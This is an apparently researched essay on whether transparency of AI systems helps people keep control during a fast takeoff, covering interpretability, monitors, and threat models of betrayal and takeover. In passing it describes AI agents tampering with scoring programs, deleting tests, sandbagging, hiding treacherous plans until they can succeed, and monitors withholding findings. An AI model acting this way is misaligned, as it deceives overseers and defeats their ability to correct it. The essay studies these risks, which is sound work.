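# Transparency of AI systems and human control during a fast takeoff

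## Background: human control, takeoff and how AI systems are built

An AI system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect it, understand why it acts as it does, predict what it will do and check their conclusions. Human control is the ability of people to notice what an AI system is doing and to correct, restrict or stop it in time. AI safety researchers commonly expect transparent systems to be easier to control. Much of their worry is about a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If that period lasted weeks or months, people would have very little time to find out what a new system was doing and fix any problems.

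### How developers build AI systems

A conventional program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, and another programmer can usually work out the reasons for them by reading the code. Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method, in which a model learns a task from examples, with ordinary software engineering, in which programmers write the instructions by hand.

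The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple, connected processing units loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. When the network processes an input, each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed.

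A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word or part of a word, and computes which token is likely to come next. At the start of training, its weights are more or less random and its predictions are useless. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody decides what a particular weight should be. For example, in a network that learns from images, the early layers often end up responding to edges and the later ones to faces, though no engineer designed them to do so.

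Developers then refine the model, in part through reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers also train reasoning models, which write text for their own use, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" to a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A reasoning model first wrote out the case for a pencil, for coffee beans and for a candle, and then answered correctly. Developers turn such a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools like a web browser and letting it work through many steps towards a goal.

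The people who hold a model's weights can read every weight and record every activation, but neither comes with an explanation. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, contrasted AI with aviation in a 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He said that engineers have a principled understanding of how to build an aeroplane, whereas in AI the training algorithms do the designing, and people set them up and let them run.

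Interpretability tries to recover the missing explanation of a model's behaviour after the fact, by studying the model's internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research compiled from the views of many specialists, reports progress but finds that the field's concepts and practical methods still need work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

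Opacity matters more because training isn't guaranteed to give models the goals their developers intended. Reinforcement learning scores what a model does, and a model whose goal is to help the user can produce the same outputs during training as one whose goal is to please whoever gives the scores. Their behavior would differ only later, in a situation where helping the user and pleasing the scorer require different actions. A system that pursues goals its developers did not intend is misaligned. Ngo told Filan that he uses the word more narrowly, for systems that seek power over the world for themselves. The broader sense also includes many systems that are merely annoying, so misalignment in that sense doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe.

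### Takeoff, and why fast need not mean sudden

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence is AI that performs far better than people do. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) defines the takeoff period as the time AGIs take to get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff is one that lasts weeks or months.

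Other writers use "takeoff" for different intervals, which makes their forecasts easy to misread. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compares several definitions, including one based on economic growth by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that this takes under three months, 25% that it takes under a year and 50% that it takes under three years, but warned that the numbers were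 not robust. This interval starts well before Ngo's. Davidson's separate estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence is closer to what Ngo means by takeoff, and his guess was less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

AI's capabilities matter more for human control than its economic effects so far. A company could run a very capable system internally long before it affected output statistics. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would arrive while AI was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

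Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. It is discontinuous if ability jumps, with no systems of intermediate ability along the way. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away. Assuming no jumps, Davidson still put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year by his measure. He argued that AI that can do every cognitive task may not be much harder to build than AI that can do 20% of them, and that AI will probably be improving very quickly once it reaches the 20% mark. In his takeoffs of under a year, a central part of the speed comes from developers rapidly spending more on training runs by using a larger share of the world's chips. AI would also speed up AI research. He guessed that at the 20% mark it would already be multiplying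 the pace of that research by something like 1.3 to 1.8, and that the multiplier would grow from there. Takeoff could be slower if AI is unusually good at some tasks and unusually bad at others, because the last tasks would then take far longer than the first. He put about 40% on a takeoff of more than five years.

Calling smooth progress "slow" has confused this debate. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

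Ngo describes the feedback in terms of a small increase in ability, δ. Suppose an AI that is better by δ can build a successor that is better by kδ. The generation after that gains k²δ, and so on. If k is 2, each generation improves by twice as much as the last. If k is 0.5, each gain is half the last, and all the later generations together never add more than the original δ. Nobody knows what k is, and Ngo grants that general intelligence still lacks a precise definition, so there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

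Even with a large k, the speed of a takeoff in calendar time depends on how long each generation takes, because k measures only the gain per generation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this generation time a neglected parameter. He shows that growth can head for infinity at a finite date (a vertical asymptote) only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, so a fast takeoff doesn't need a mathematical singularity.

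Ngo's evidence suggests that progress will be fast but doesn't settle when. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play Go and two video games, each went quickly from strong amateur to superhuman play after a long period of development. This evidence is only suggestive, because games offer unlimited practice and a clear winner, and most research offers neither. Ngo also argues that a sudden jump is unlikely because many groups are competing to build general AI, so one of them probably won't stumble on a huge easy gain. Computing power also grows fairly continuously, and chess programs improved steadily for decades. All of this is consistent with continuous, accelerating progress. He adds that the feedback might make little difference until AI is already superintelligent, in which case the takeoff, as he defines it, would still be slow.

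Human control depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time people need to react. Ngo told Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up, but that it could plausibly be shorter than the time governments, or even the field of machine learning, would need to change course. Continuous progress would give people weaker systems to study before stronger ones arrived, but if it were also fast, they would have less time to study each one.

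### Two disasters and four factors

The question of whether transparency helps people stay in control comes from the "Control" section of *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo starts by observing that the more intelligent party does not automatically win. He doubts that one modern human, sent back to the Stone Age with only their far greater knowledge, could take over. Taking over the world is hard, and people in power tend to act when they see their position eroding. But greater intelligence has historically brought power through new technology and large-scale coordination. If misaligned AGIs were much better at both than people and aligned AGIs combined, Ngo would expect them to end up with most of the resources, unless something constrained them or they coordinated badly.

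Ngo describes two ways this could happen. One is a gradual loss of influence, an idea he takes from Christiano. Companies and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it does the work better, until people could no longer recover if the automated systems all failed together. This can happen without any single system seizing power. Ngo compares it with the power that large corporations already hold against the wishes of many people, but corporations have human staff, who pull them somewhat towards human values. The other way is a seizure of power by one system, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom have described. A single AGI, working largely apart from the wider economy, makes technological breakthroughs that give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. How plausible this is depends mainly on how fast AI develops, since slower progress gives others time to catch up.

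Ngo then names four factors that affect whether people can keep control of AGIs that are not fully aligned:

- the speed of AI development
- the transparency of AI systems, by which he means that people can understand and predict a system's thoughts and behaviour
- constrained deployment, for example running a system on secure hardware and allowing it only pre-approved actions
- political and economic coordination among people

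Constrained deployment is on the list because AGI would be software and, unlike the time traveller in the Stone Age, could be in many places at once. A trained model costs far less to run than to train, so whoever has one can run many copies. A misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack the hardware to copy itself.

The factors depend on one another, and takeoff speed affects all of them. Researchers who have learned to interpret one model may find their methods obsolete when the next design arrives. Governments that could agree on rules over a few decades may fail to do so in a few months. Constrained deployment needs coordination, because a locked-down system is less useful than a competitor's unrestricted one. Based on trends in 2020, Ngo thought it more likely that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone than that deployment would be constrained.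 Transparency can help with coordination as well as with shutting down a dangerous system, because solid evidence that an AI was planning to deceive its operators would give rival companies and governments a reason to agree on limits. An inspection method that takes a month to apply is useful if the next model is a year away, but much less so if it is three weeks away.

A reader who commented on Ngo's essay objected to its picture of people on one side and AI on the other. The reader argued that people will recruit AGIs as allies against other people, and will remove constraints and accept risks to get ahead. This seems right, and it makes the problem harder than a mere failure to coordinate, because an operator who can see that a system is unsafe may decide to use it anyway.

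Ngo thinks the realistic point to plan for is when AIs become much better than people at safety research, rather than expecting people to control arbitrarily intelligent machines forever on their own. He wants those AIs to be aligned and developers to use their research to build the successors. Filan objected that good safety research takes skilled planning and a good grasp of what people care about, and that a system with both might already be able to manipulate the people it works for. Ngo agreed that nobody could simply tell an AI to solve the problem and trust the answer. He hoped AI would overtake people at research before it overtook them at gaining power, since evolution shaped humans far more for competing over resources than for mathematics. If that conjecture holds, transparency only needs to help people supervise AIs that are somewhat better researchers than they are, until people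 can get trustworthy help.

AI already does part of the work of building AI, which makes the problem a practical one in 2026. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. The paper warns that people may end up with little or no oversight of such work. But CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, notes that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. People also still choose the research goals and validate the results, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). However,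 researchers have to understand the work well enough to spot errors before they can validate a result, and that gets harder as AI does more of the work.

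## What it means for an AI system to be transparent

Ngo's definition of transparency, that people can understand and predict a system's thoughts and behaviour, joins two abilities that they can have separately. It also takes for granted that people can look at the system in the first place and can check what they conclude. That makes four abilities:

- access: people can examine the system, for example by reading its weights, recording its activations or going through a log of its actions
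- understanding: people know what causes the system to act as it does
- prediction: people can say in advance what the system will do
- verification: people can check a claim about the system, or an answer it gives, without taking anyone's word for it

A programmer who reads a short conventional program usually gets all four at once. With neural networks they come apart.

### Having one ability without the others

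Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. This gives people complete access to the model but doesn't explain its answers. To understand those answers, researchers still have to experiment on the model's internals. Access to the weights is valuable because most of these experiments are impossible for someone who can only send the model text through a company's server.

People can also predict a system's behaviour without understanding the system. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this behavioural science and says he thinks it could become far more powerful for AI than it has been for human psychology. Researchers can run a model on an enormous range of inputs. If it does something worrying on a few of them, such as attempting blackmail, they can vary those inputs to find what triggers the behaviour, and repeat the exercise after every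 change to the model's training. Psychologists, by contrast, can test people only slowly, at great expense and within ethical limits.

The less the tests resemble the situation that matters, the less reliable these predictions are. Carlsmith's main worry is that some situations are too dangerous to test, because a system with a real chance to escape human control might take it. Researchers then have to extrapolate from safe inputs to dangerous ones, and a system that was predictable in every test may be opaque on the dangerous inputs. To learn beforehand that a model was being helpful merely to please its scorer, they would need some knowledge of what causes its behaviour.

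Carlsmith doesn't count behavioural science as transparency, because it leaves the inside of the system as opaque as before. Ngo's definition includes prediction, so a well-tested black box is partly transparent under it. Either usage works as long as nobody treats a good test record as evidence about situations unlike the tests.

A computer can verify a mathematical proof even if no person can follow the argument. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which the author of a proof spells out every step, and a computer checks that each follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps.

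Suppose a Lean proof ran to a million lines. No mathematician could keep track of it all, but they could read the statement at the top, which might be ten lines long, and check that it expresses the question they wanted answered. If the computer then accepts the proof, they have excellent grounds to believe the theorem. They may still not know why it is true, which assumption is crucial, or whether the same method would solve a related problem. The difference between checking a proof and understanding it can matter for the October proofs even if they are far shorter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major AI-produced results, and there would be little need for them if checking and understanding were the same.

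Experts have to verify any proof that lacks a formal check. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It also warned that October results without a Lean version could contain errors. The day after the October release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. A smaller release can be formalised in full. In August, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page manuscript, with Lean proofs in which a computer had verified every step (Quartz, 2026).

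A Lean proof verifies a model's answer but doesn't make the model any less opaque. Nobody can infer from a correct theorem why the model tried that approach, or whether it would follow instructions if put in charge of a company's servers. Verifying the model itself in the same way would require a formal statement of what it means for an agent not to be misaligned, and nobody has one.

### Faithfulness, monitorability and disclosure

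Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what caused the behaviour. It is easy to confuse with transparency because a reasoning model's chain of thought is readable. Readers who see an orderly argument followed by an answer tend to assume the argument produced the answer. If something else did, they only think they understand the behaviour, which can be worse than knowing they don't, because they stop looking for the real cause.

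*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, distinguishes two ways of testing an explanation of a model's behaviour. Researchers can check whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do, or they can remove a cue from the input and see whether the behaviour depends on that cue as the explanation claims. The two tests can give different results. For example, a model might reject loan applications because of the applicant's postcode but give low income as the reason. Since poor applicants tend to live in poor areas, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. But if a researcher raises the income on a rejected application and leaves the postcode unchanged, the model will reject it again, so the explanation fails the second test.

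Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, which may be a person or another AI, can infer a given property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. A model's behaviour can be monitorable without being fully understood. If an agent is told to make a program pass its tests and it deletes the tests, the monitor can see the deletion in the command log without knowing why it happened. Pu and colleagues point out more generally that observable traces may reveal a violation without identifying the computation behind it. Monitorability also varies by property, so a log that exposes deleted tests may be useless for working out whether the agent is holding back effort.

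In journalism and regulation, "transparency" often means disclosure, where a company publishes information about its models, such as the training data, the computing power used and the results of safety tests. Pu and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense. For them, transparency makes relevant information about a system's data, design, operation and limitations available, while interpretability helps people understand the system. Ngo's use of "transparency" emphasizes understanding.

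The October release shows that disclosure and verification are largely independent. OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, estimated the computing power used and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing either. However, judging the model's capability requires the number of problems it attempted, because a list of successes doesn't show how often it fails. A company can also disclose everything it knows about a model and still not understand it.

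For Pu and colleagues, control requires transparency and also practical means to redirect, interrupt or correct a system. People could understand a system thoroughly and still lack any means of stopping it. Pu and colleagues distinguish both transparency and control from corrigibility, which is whether the system cooperates when authorised people try to correct it or shut it down.

### Transparent to whom, about what

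A claim that a system is transparent is incomplete until it specifies to whom the system is transparent, about what, how fast and with what error rate.

Transparency depends on the reader because people differ in skill and access. An engineer with the weights and interpretability tools can answer questions that an outside auditor with only a chat window cannot. A proof can be clear to a number theorist and incomprehensible to most other people. Before OpenAI released the model's work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, people edited the write-up to make it more readable. The edits made the result more transparent without changing the mathematics.

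Some questions about a model are also much harder to answer than others. Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means that researchers can pick a piece of a model and work out what it does. Worst-case transparency means that they can answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain kind of reasoning anywhere. Hubinger argues that safety mostly depends on worst-case transparency, since people need to know that no part of the model is dangerous. A team could understand 95% of a network's components and still be unable to rule out a plan to deceive its operators, because the plan might be in the other 5% or in the way the understood parts interact.

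When a system improves itself, people may be able to read its changes without being able to predict their effects. In recursive self-improvement, as Pu and colleagues define it, the system also revises and reuses the mechanism that produces its later improvements. They describe three versions of an AI agent that writes software and keeps submitting untested code. The simplest adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. Anyone can read that line and guess its effect. Another version changes the rule that selects examples for its future training, so that more of them involve missed tests. This rule may be just as readable, but its effect appears only in what the model learns from those examples. The recursive version rewrites the procedure that produces such rules. A reviewer might understand every word of the new procedure and still have little idea how the agent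 will behave several rounds later. Pu and colleagues therefore want people to retest explanations and controls on each successor, since an explanation that was faithful for one version may be wrong for the next.

Speed and error rate determine whether an operator can use an inspection method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor reads each change an AI makes to a company's software and flags deliberate sabotage. It catches 95% of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. If 100 out of 10,000 changes are sabotage, the monitor catches 95, misses five and also flags 198 honest changes. Only about a third of its 293 flags are correct. If an engineer needs an hour to check each flag, clearing them takes more than seven working weeks. The monitor might be excellent if the AI made the 10,000 changes over a year, but it would be close to useless if the AI made them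 in a day. If five missed changes are enough to do serious damage, the monitor isn't good enough at either speed.

### Six routes to a transparent system

Hubinger lists three ways to get a transparent model. Developers can build tools to inspect a trained model, reward the model during training for being transparent, or choose a design that is easier to understand from the start. Carlsmith also has three categories, based on how each deals with the opacity of today's machine learning. Open agency builds a more transparent agent out of parts that remain opaque. Interpretability makes the models themselves less opaque. A new paradigm would replace machine learning with a technology that people understand because of how it is built. The two lists overlap roughly as follows.

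| What developers change | Hubinger's route | Carlsmith's route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tools for studying a finished model | Inspection | Interpretability |
| What training rewards | Training | Interpretability or open agency, depending on the target |
| How opaque parts fit together | Architecture | Open agency |
| The underlying technology | Architecture | New paradigm |

Inspection has the advantage that developers can apply it to models they already have, but it has traditionally taken a lot of human labour. *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021), which compares Hubinger's three routes, gives the example of researchers who looked through the first layer of an image-recognition network and judged that 28 of its 64 features were Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a particular angle. Researchers can't examine billions of weights this way unless they can automate the judgement.

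Training has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It scales well, because developers can apply an automatic transparency score to a large model as easily as to a small one, but the model may learn only to satisfy the score. Hubinger imagines developers penalising a model whenever their tools show that it cares about gold coins. They hope that it will stop caring about them, but it may go on caring in a form that the tools don't detect. He calls a tool robust to training if it keeps giving correct answers after developers train on its output, and in 2022 he judged progress towards such tools "essentially nonexistent". Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, compared rewarding a model for its reasons to the way people judge students. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* gives the same warning, that developers may end up with a model that looks right in their interface but fools them.

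Carlsmith explains open agency by comparing an AI agent to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider can follow what the company is doing if the employees write down their plans and reasons in memos that reflect what really drives the company. The chain of thought in current AI agents is the most prominent example. This transparency can fail if the memos are unfaithful or the employees are disloyal. If the opaque parts of an AI agent are capable agents themselves, they might pursue their own goals or coordinate in ways that the readable text doesn't show.

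A reader of *Transparency Trichotomy* objected that, whichever of these routes is taken, nobody knows what "understanding a model" has to involve to rule out bad behaviour. An inspector who has found all the edge detectors might not notice that they are wired together into a search algorithm. A developer who wants to reward transparency doesn't know which score to use, and a designer doesn't know which features of a design matter. The reply was that the problem is indeed much the same for every route, but that the choice of route affects what kind of understanding to look for. That is a fair defence of using the lists to organise research, but it doesn't answer the objection. A developer who claims to have made a model transparent still has to explain which bad behaviours that would rule out.

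### Whether readable designs can compete

Ngo's example of a readable design is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible moves and likely replies. Someone who looks at the tree can see what it is planning before it plays. This works only because the rules of Go give AlphaGo an exact model of the game, so every branch leads to a board position that a person can set up and look at. An agent that acts in the wider world can't have an exact model of it. It has to plan with a compressed, learned model, whose states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

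Even AlphaGo's tree only partly explains its moves. A neural network helps to evaluate each position, and the tree doesn't show how the network arrives at its evaluations. *Transparency Trichotomy* makes a similar point about MuZero, a later DeepMind program that also combines tree search with neural networks. One of MuZero's networks is called the "value net" because its designers hoped it would compute the value of a position, but nothing in the training guarantees that it computes that and nothing else.

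Readable designs can also become unreadable when developers scale them up or optimize them heavily. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow with five variables and daunting with five million. *Transparency Trichotomy* also describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm designed an electronic circuit, a kind of object that is normally easy to understand. The circuit needed a logic gate that was not connected to the rest of it, because the design exploited physical interactions that nobody had foreseen.

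Ngo suspected in 2020 that transparency-friendly designs would perform worse than opaque ones, and *Transparency Trichotomy* found a year later that none matched them. This still seems true of whole systems. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that no other paradigm was remotely as powerful as machine learning. The models that Pu and colleagues cite for the latest advances in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are both large neural networks.

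Partly readable designs have done better. Reasoning models write out at least some of their working, and many of the self-improving agents that Pu and colleagues survey store what they learn as text. Reviewers can read this text, trace its source and delete it, though copies of its content may survive elsewhere. If an agent stores a lesson in an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), reviewers can't read the lesson, but they can switch off the adapter and see what changes. Once developers merge the lesson into the main weights, they can only correct the model and test whether its behaviour has changed.

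However, readable text helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a self-improving agent whose test problems had been tampered with. The agent added a lasting instruction to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean problems. In the run the researchers tested, the instruction disappeared only when the agent improved itself on problems that explicitly penalised the flaw.

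Carlsmith expects open agency to reduce performance eventually, and to reduce it more as developers force more of the important thinking into readable form. Developers could often reach the same ability faster and more cheaply by letting the parts share an opaque memory, or by training the whole system end to end. He thinks the lost performance may sometimes be worth accepting. Even a system too expensive for everyday use could supply occasional work that people trust, including safety research. He also suggests that a new paradigm doesn't have to be ready in time for human-level AI, because AI systems of roughly human ability could help find one before anybody builds a superintelligence, though he describes this as mostly a promissory note.

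## The argument that transparency helps people stay in control

Ngo makes the case for transparency in a sentence: people who could tell that a system was planning treachery could shut it down before it had the chance to act. Spelled out, this argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned system that will cause serious harm forms the plan, or the disposition to cause it, before it acts.
2. The plan or disposition leaves a trace that people can read.
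3. Overseers read the trace correctly and in time.
4. They are willing and able to act on it.
5. Acting on the trace, or training against it, does not merely teach the system to leave no trace.

If one of these fails for a particular system, transparency won't stop that system, though some other safeguard might.

### Harm that nobody plans

In a gradual loss of influence, every AI system might be doing what its owner asked. Even an inspector who could read each one perfectly would then find no plan to disempower people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, calls harms like this structural risks. They arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment wouldn't have prevented them. The strategy leaves them aside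 because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. It also leaves aside mistakes, such as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An inspector would find no bad intention there either, but an overseer who could see what the AI believed about the line might notice the error.

Transparency can still help with part of the gradual scenario. In Ngo's description, the AIs lose their reason to obey human laws once people can no longer recover from a joint failure of their automated systems. An AI that would stop obeying at that point is already disposed to obey only while doing so benefits it. Thousands of copies of the same model would share this disposition, so finding it in one copy would be a warning about all of them. Transparency is much less useful against the slow handover that comes before, because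 people then need to know how many decisions they have delegated and whether they could take them back, and they can't learn that by studying a model's activations.

Even a system that does plan harm may start planning only after its developers have finished inspecting it. *Truth and Advantage* describes developers who don't want their AI to notice that the Earth is round. They can train it to avoid the subject, but over a long deployment it will come across some sign of the Earth's shape. Inspecting the AI during training wouldn't reveal a belief that the Earth is round, because it doesn't have that belief yet.

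A commenter on *Transparency and AGI safety*, a post by jylin04 from about January 2021, raised a similar problem: an AI that runs a paperclip factory might arrive at a catastrophic plan after deployment by being very good at making paperclips. jylin04 replied that if developers freeze the weights, the AI can plan only with the knowledge already in them, so an AI whose weights contain nothing about biological weapons shouldn't come up with plans that involve such weapons. The commenter still expected that the AI could put such a plan together from pieces of knowledge that looked harmless. The commenter seems to be right, and the reply is even weaker for today's AI agents, which can learn from what they read while their weights stay fixed.

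A better reply, which jylin04 also gives, is to monitor the AI while it works. Even if the AI forms a plan during that work, it does so before acting, so the premise still holds. But it might act only a few seconds later, and a clean inspection before release would provide little evidence about whether the AI would later form such a plan.

### Warning signs that never come

Ngo sees an advantage in developers' ability to compare successive versions of a system. If AIs slightly less intelligent than people keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is clear evidence that more intelligent ones will try too. People would then get a warning from the AIs' behaviour, without having to examine their internal workings.

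But the warning depends on some AI attempting betrayal before it can succeed. There could instead be three misaligned models, each smarter than the last, where only the strongest makes an attempt. The weakest doesn't realise that it could betray its operators. The middle one does, but it immediately sees that they would catch it, so it behaves well. The strongest expects to succeed, so it betrays them. Ngo argues that if models that would fail always realise this as soon as they think of betrayal, there may be no behavioural warning before a model that expects to succeed.

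More testing doesn't solve this. If an aligned model and a misaligned model that is waiting for a better chance are both certain to pass a test, no number of passes changes the odds of which one is being tested. However, the middle model's computation included considering treachery and rejecting it as premature, which an aligned model's did not. Someone who could read that computation would get the warning one model earlier, while the system was still too weak to succeed. This is the main reason to look inside a system instead of relying on tests of its behaviour.

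Ngo's argument is weaker if AIs become able to think of treachery before they become good at judging whether it would succeed. They would then make clumsy attempts for a while, and people would catch some of them. Some warning signs are already visible. *Misalignment classifiers* mentions cases reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI agents tampered with the program that scored their work instead of improving the work. But nobody knows how many models are waiting to misbehave for each one that does so visibly, because a waiting model looks like a good one.

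Looking inside a model helps only if the intention leaves a trace there. A plan that the model is using to choose its actions has to be somewhere in its activations, and it may also appear in the chain of thought. A dormant disposition is harder to find because it may exist only as a pattern in the weights that has no effect until the model receives the right input. Ngo notes that researchers are nevertheless better off than neuroscientists, who struggle to measure a living brain in detail. Researchers can record everything in a network, and they can also change individual weights and activations and observe the effects.

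Good and bad intentions may look the same even when developers can record everything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this using a model that predicts what a set of sensors will show. Suppose developers use the model to choose actions that lead to good-looking readings. An action can produce these because things really are fine, or because it tampers with the sensors to fake them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests that the model must be predicting good readings for different reasons in the two cases. Normal readings agree with one another because they reflect the real world, while faked readings agree because someone designed them to look right. If the model also uses different internal mechanisms in the two cases, a detector could flag the unusual one even if nobody understood either.

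Researchers don't yet know whether such a detector can work in general. Shah and colleagues think that, in theory, honest and deceptive behaviour should come from different internal algorithms. But they wrote in 2025 that interpretability was still too immature to catch misaligned systems that pass tests by pretending to be aligned.

### Reading the trace correctly

A legible trace can still be ambiguous. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer may be a lie or an honest error. An agent that fails a test for dangerous capabilities may be unable to do the task, or it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The record of what the agent did can be the same in either case, because intent also depends on what the agent knew.

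This problem also arises when people inspect the model's internals. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chat models to have many internal concepts about how their actions affect users and what users believe. Most will be harmless or useful, since a model can't explain anything well without some idea of what the reader already thinks. A few may serve manipulation, and it may be hard to tell which. For example, a model presumably uses a concept of deception both when it deceives someone and when it checks its own draft for misleading sentences.

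Overseers can do better by combining evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internals. Some behaviour is hard to explain innocently. For example, the agents that tampered with their scoring program could report afterwards that they had known it was against the specification. In less obvious cases, evidence from a model's internals can help researchers choose between explanations of its behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives the example of an AI that sabotages alignment research. Internal evidence could support or undermine the theory that it did so because it is dangerously misaligned.

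People would also have to read the trace in time, which a fast takeoff would make much harder. Shah and colleagues propose that an AI monitor that uses little compute should look at everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that use more. This would let oversight keep up with far more output than people could read. But the argument then also assumes that the monitors will report what they find, and they might withhold it if they are misaligned themselves.

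### Knowing and being able to stop

Even if the overseers have read the trace correctly, they may still have to persuade other people, and Redwood Research doubts that evidence from a model's internals would be enough. In its example, a tool that extracts a model's honest predictions indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But nobody can see how the action would lead to those consequences, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doesn't expect the relevant people to respond with strong measures that require sacrifices, even if theory and experiments both support the tool. It thinks they would need to see bad behaviour that they can understand.

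This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's argument. A patient misaligned model shows people no bad behaviour, so they most need to examine its internals when the results would convince the fewest people.

Redwood Research describes several ways to reduce the problem. Researchers could use internal evidence to find an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, and show people what it did. They would have to be careful, because a hard enough search might make any model look misaligned. Employees who believe the evidence could also tighten the controls on a model without waiting for everyone to agree. A company could also commit in advance by signing a contract that takes effect if a detector gives a certain result. Redwood Research likens such a contract to a wager on misalignment, with the more worried people on one side and the less worried on the other. Advance commitment looks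 like the most useful of these ideas, because people would agree on the response before they had a valuable product to lose.

People can also be convinced that a system is dangerous and still be unable to stop it. Before deployment, stopping it just means not releasing it. Afterwards, they need a way to revoke its access and reach every copy, which depends on how tightly they restricted it initially. If the danger comes from a competitor's system, they also need the competitor or a government to act. Ngo is pessimistic about this kind of coordination, noting that people haven't coordinated adequately to prevent global warming even though it is well documented and worsens gradually.

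### Training against a detector

If people respond to a bad trace by training the model until the trace goes away, they may only stop it from showing up on the detector, as in Hubinger's example of the model that cares about gold coins. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) explains the problem with a calculation. In its example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 90% of them produce a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. If the developer trains 1,000 AIs using random ideas from the list, 100 are aligned, of which 90 pass, and 900 are misaligned, of which 90 also pass. An AI that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

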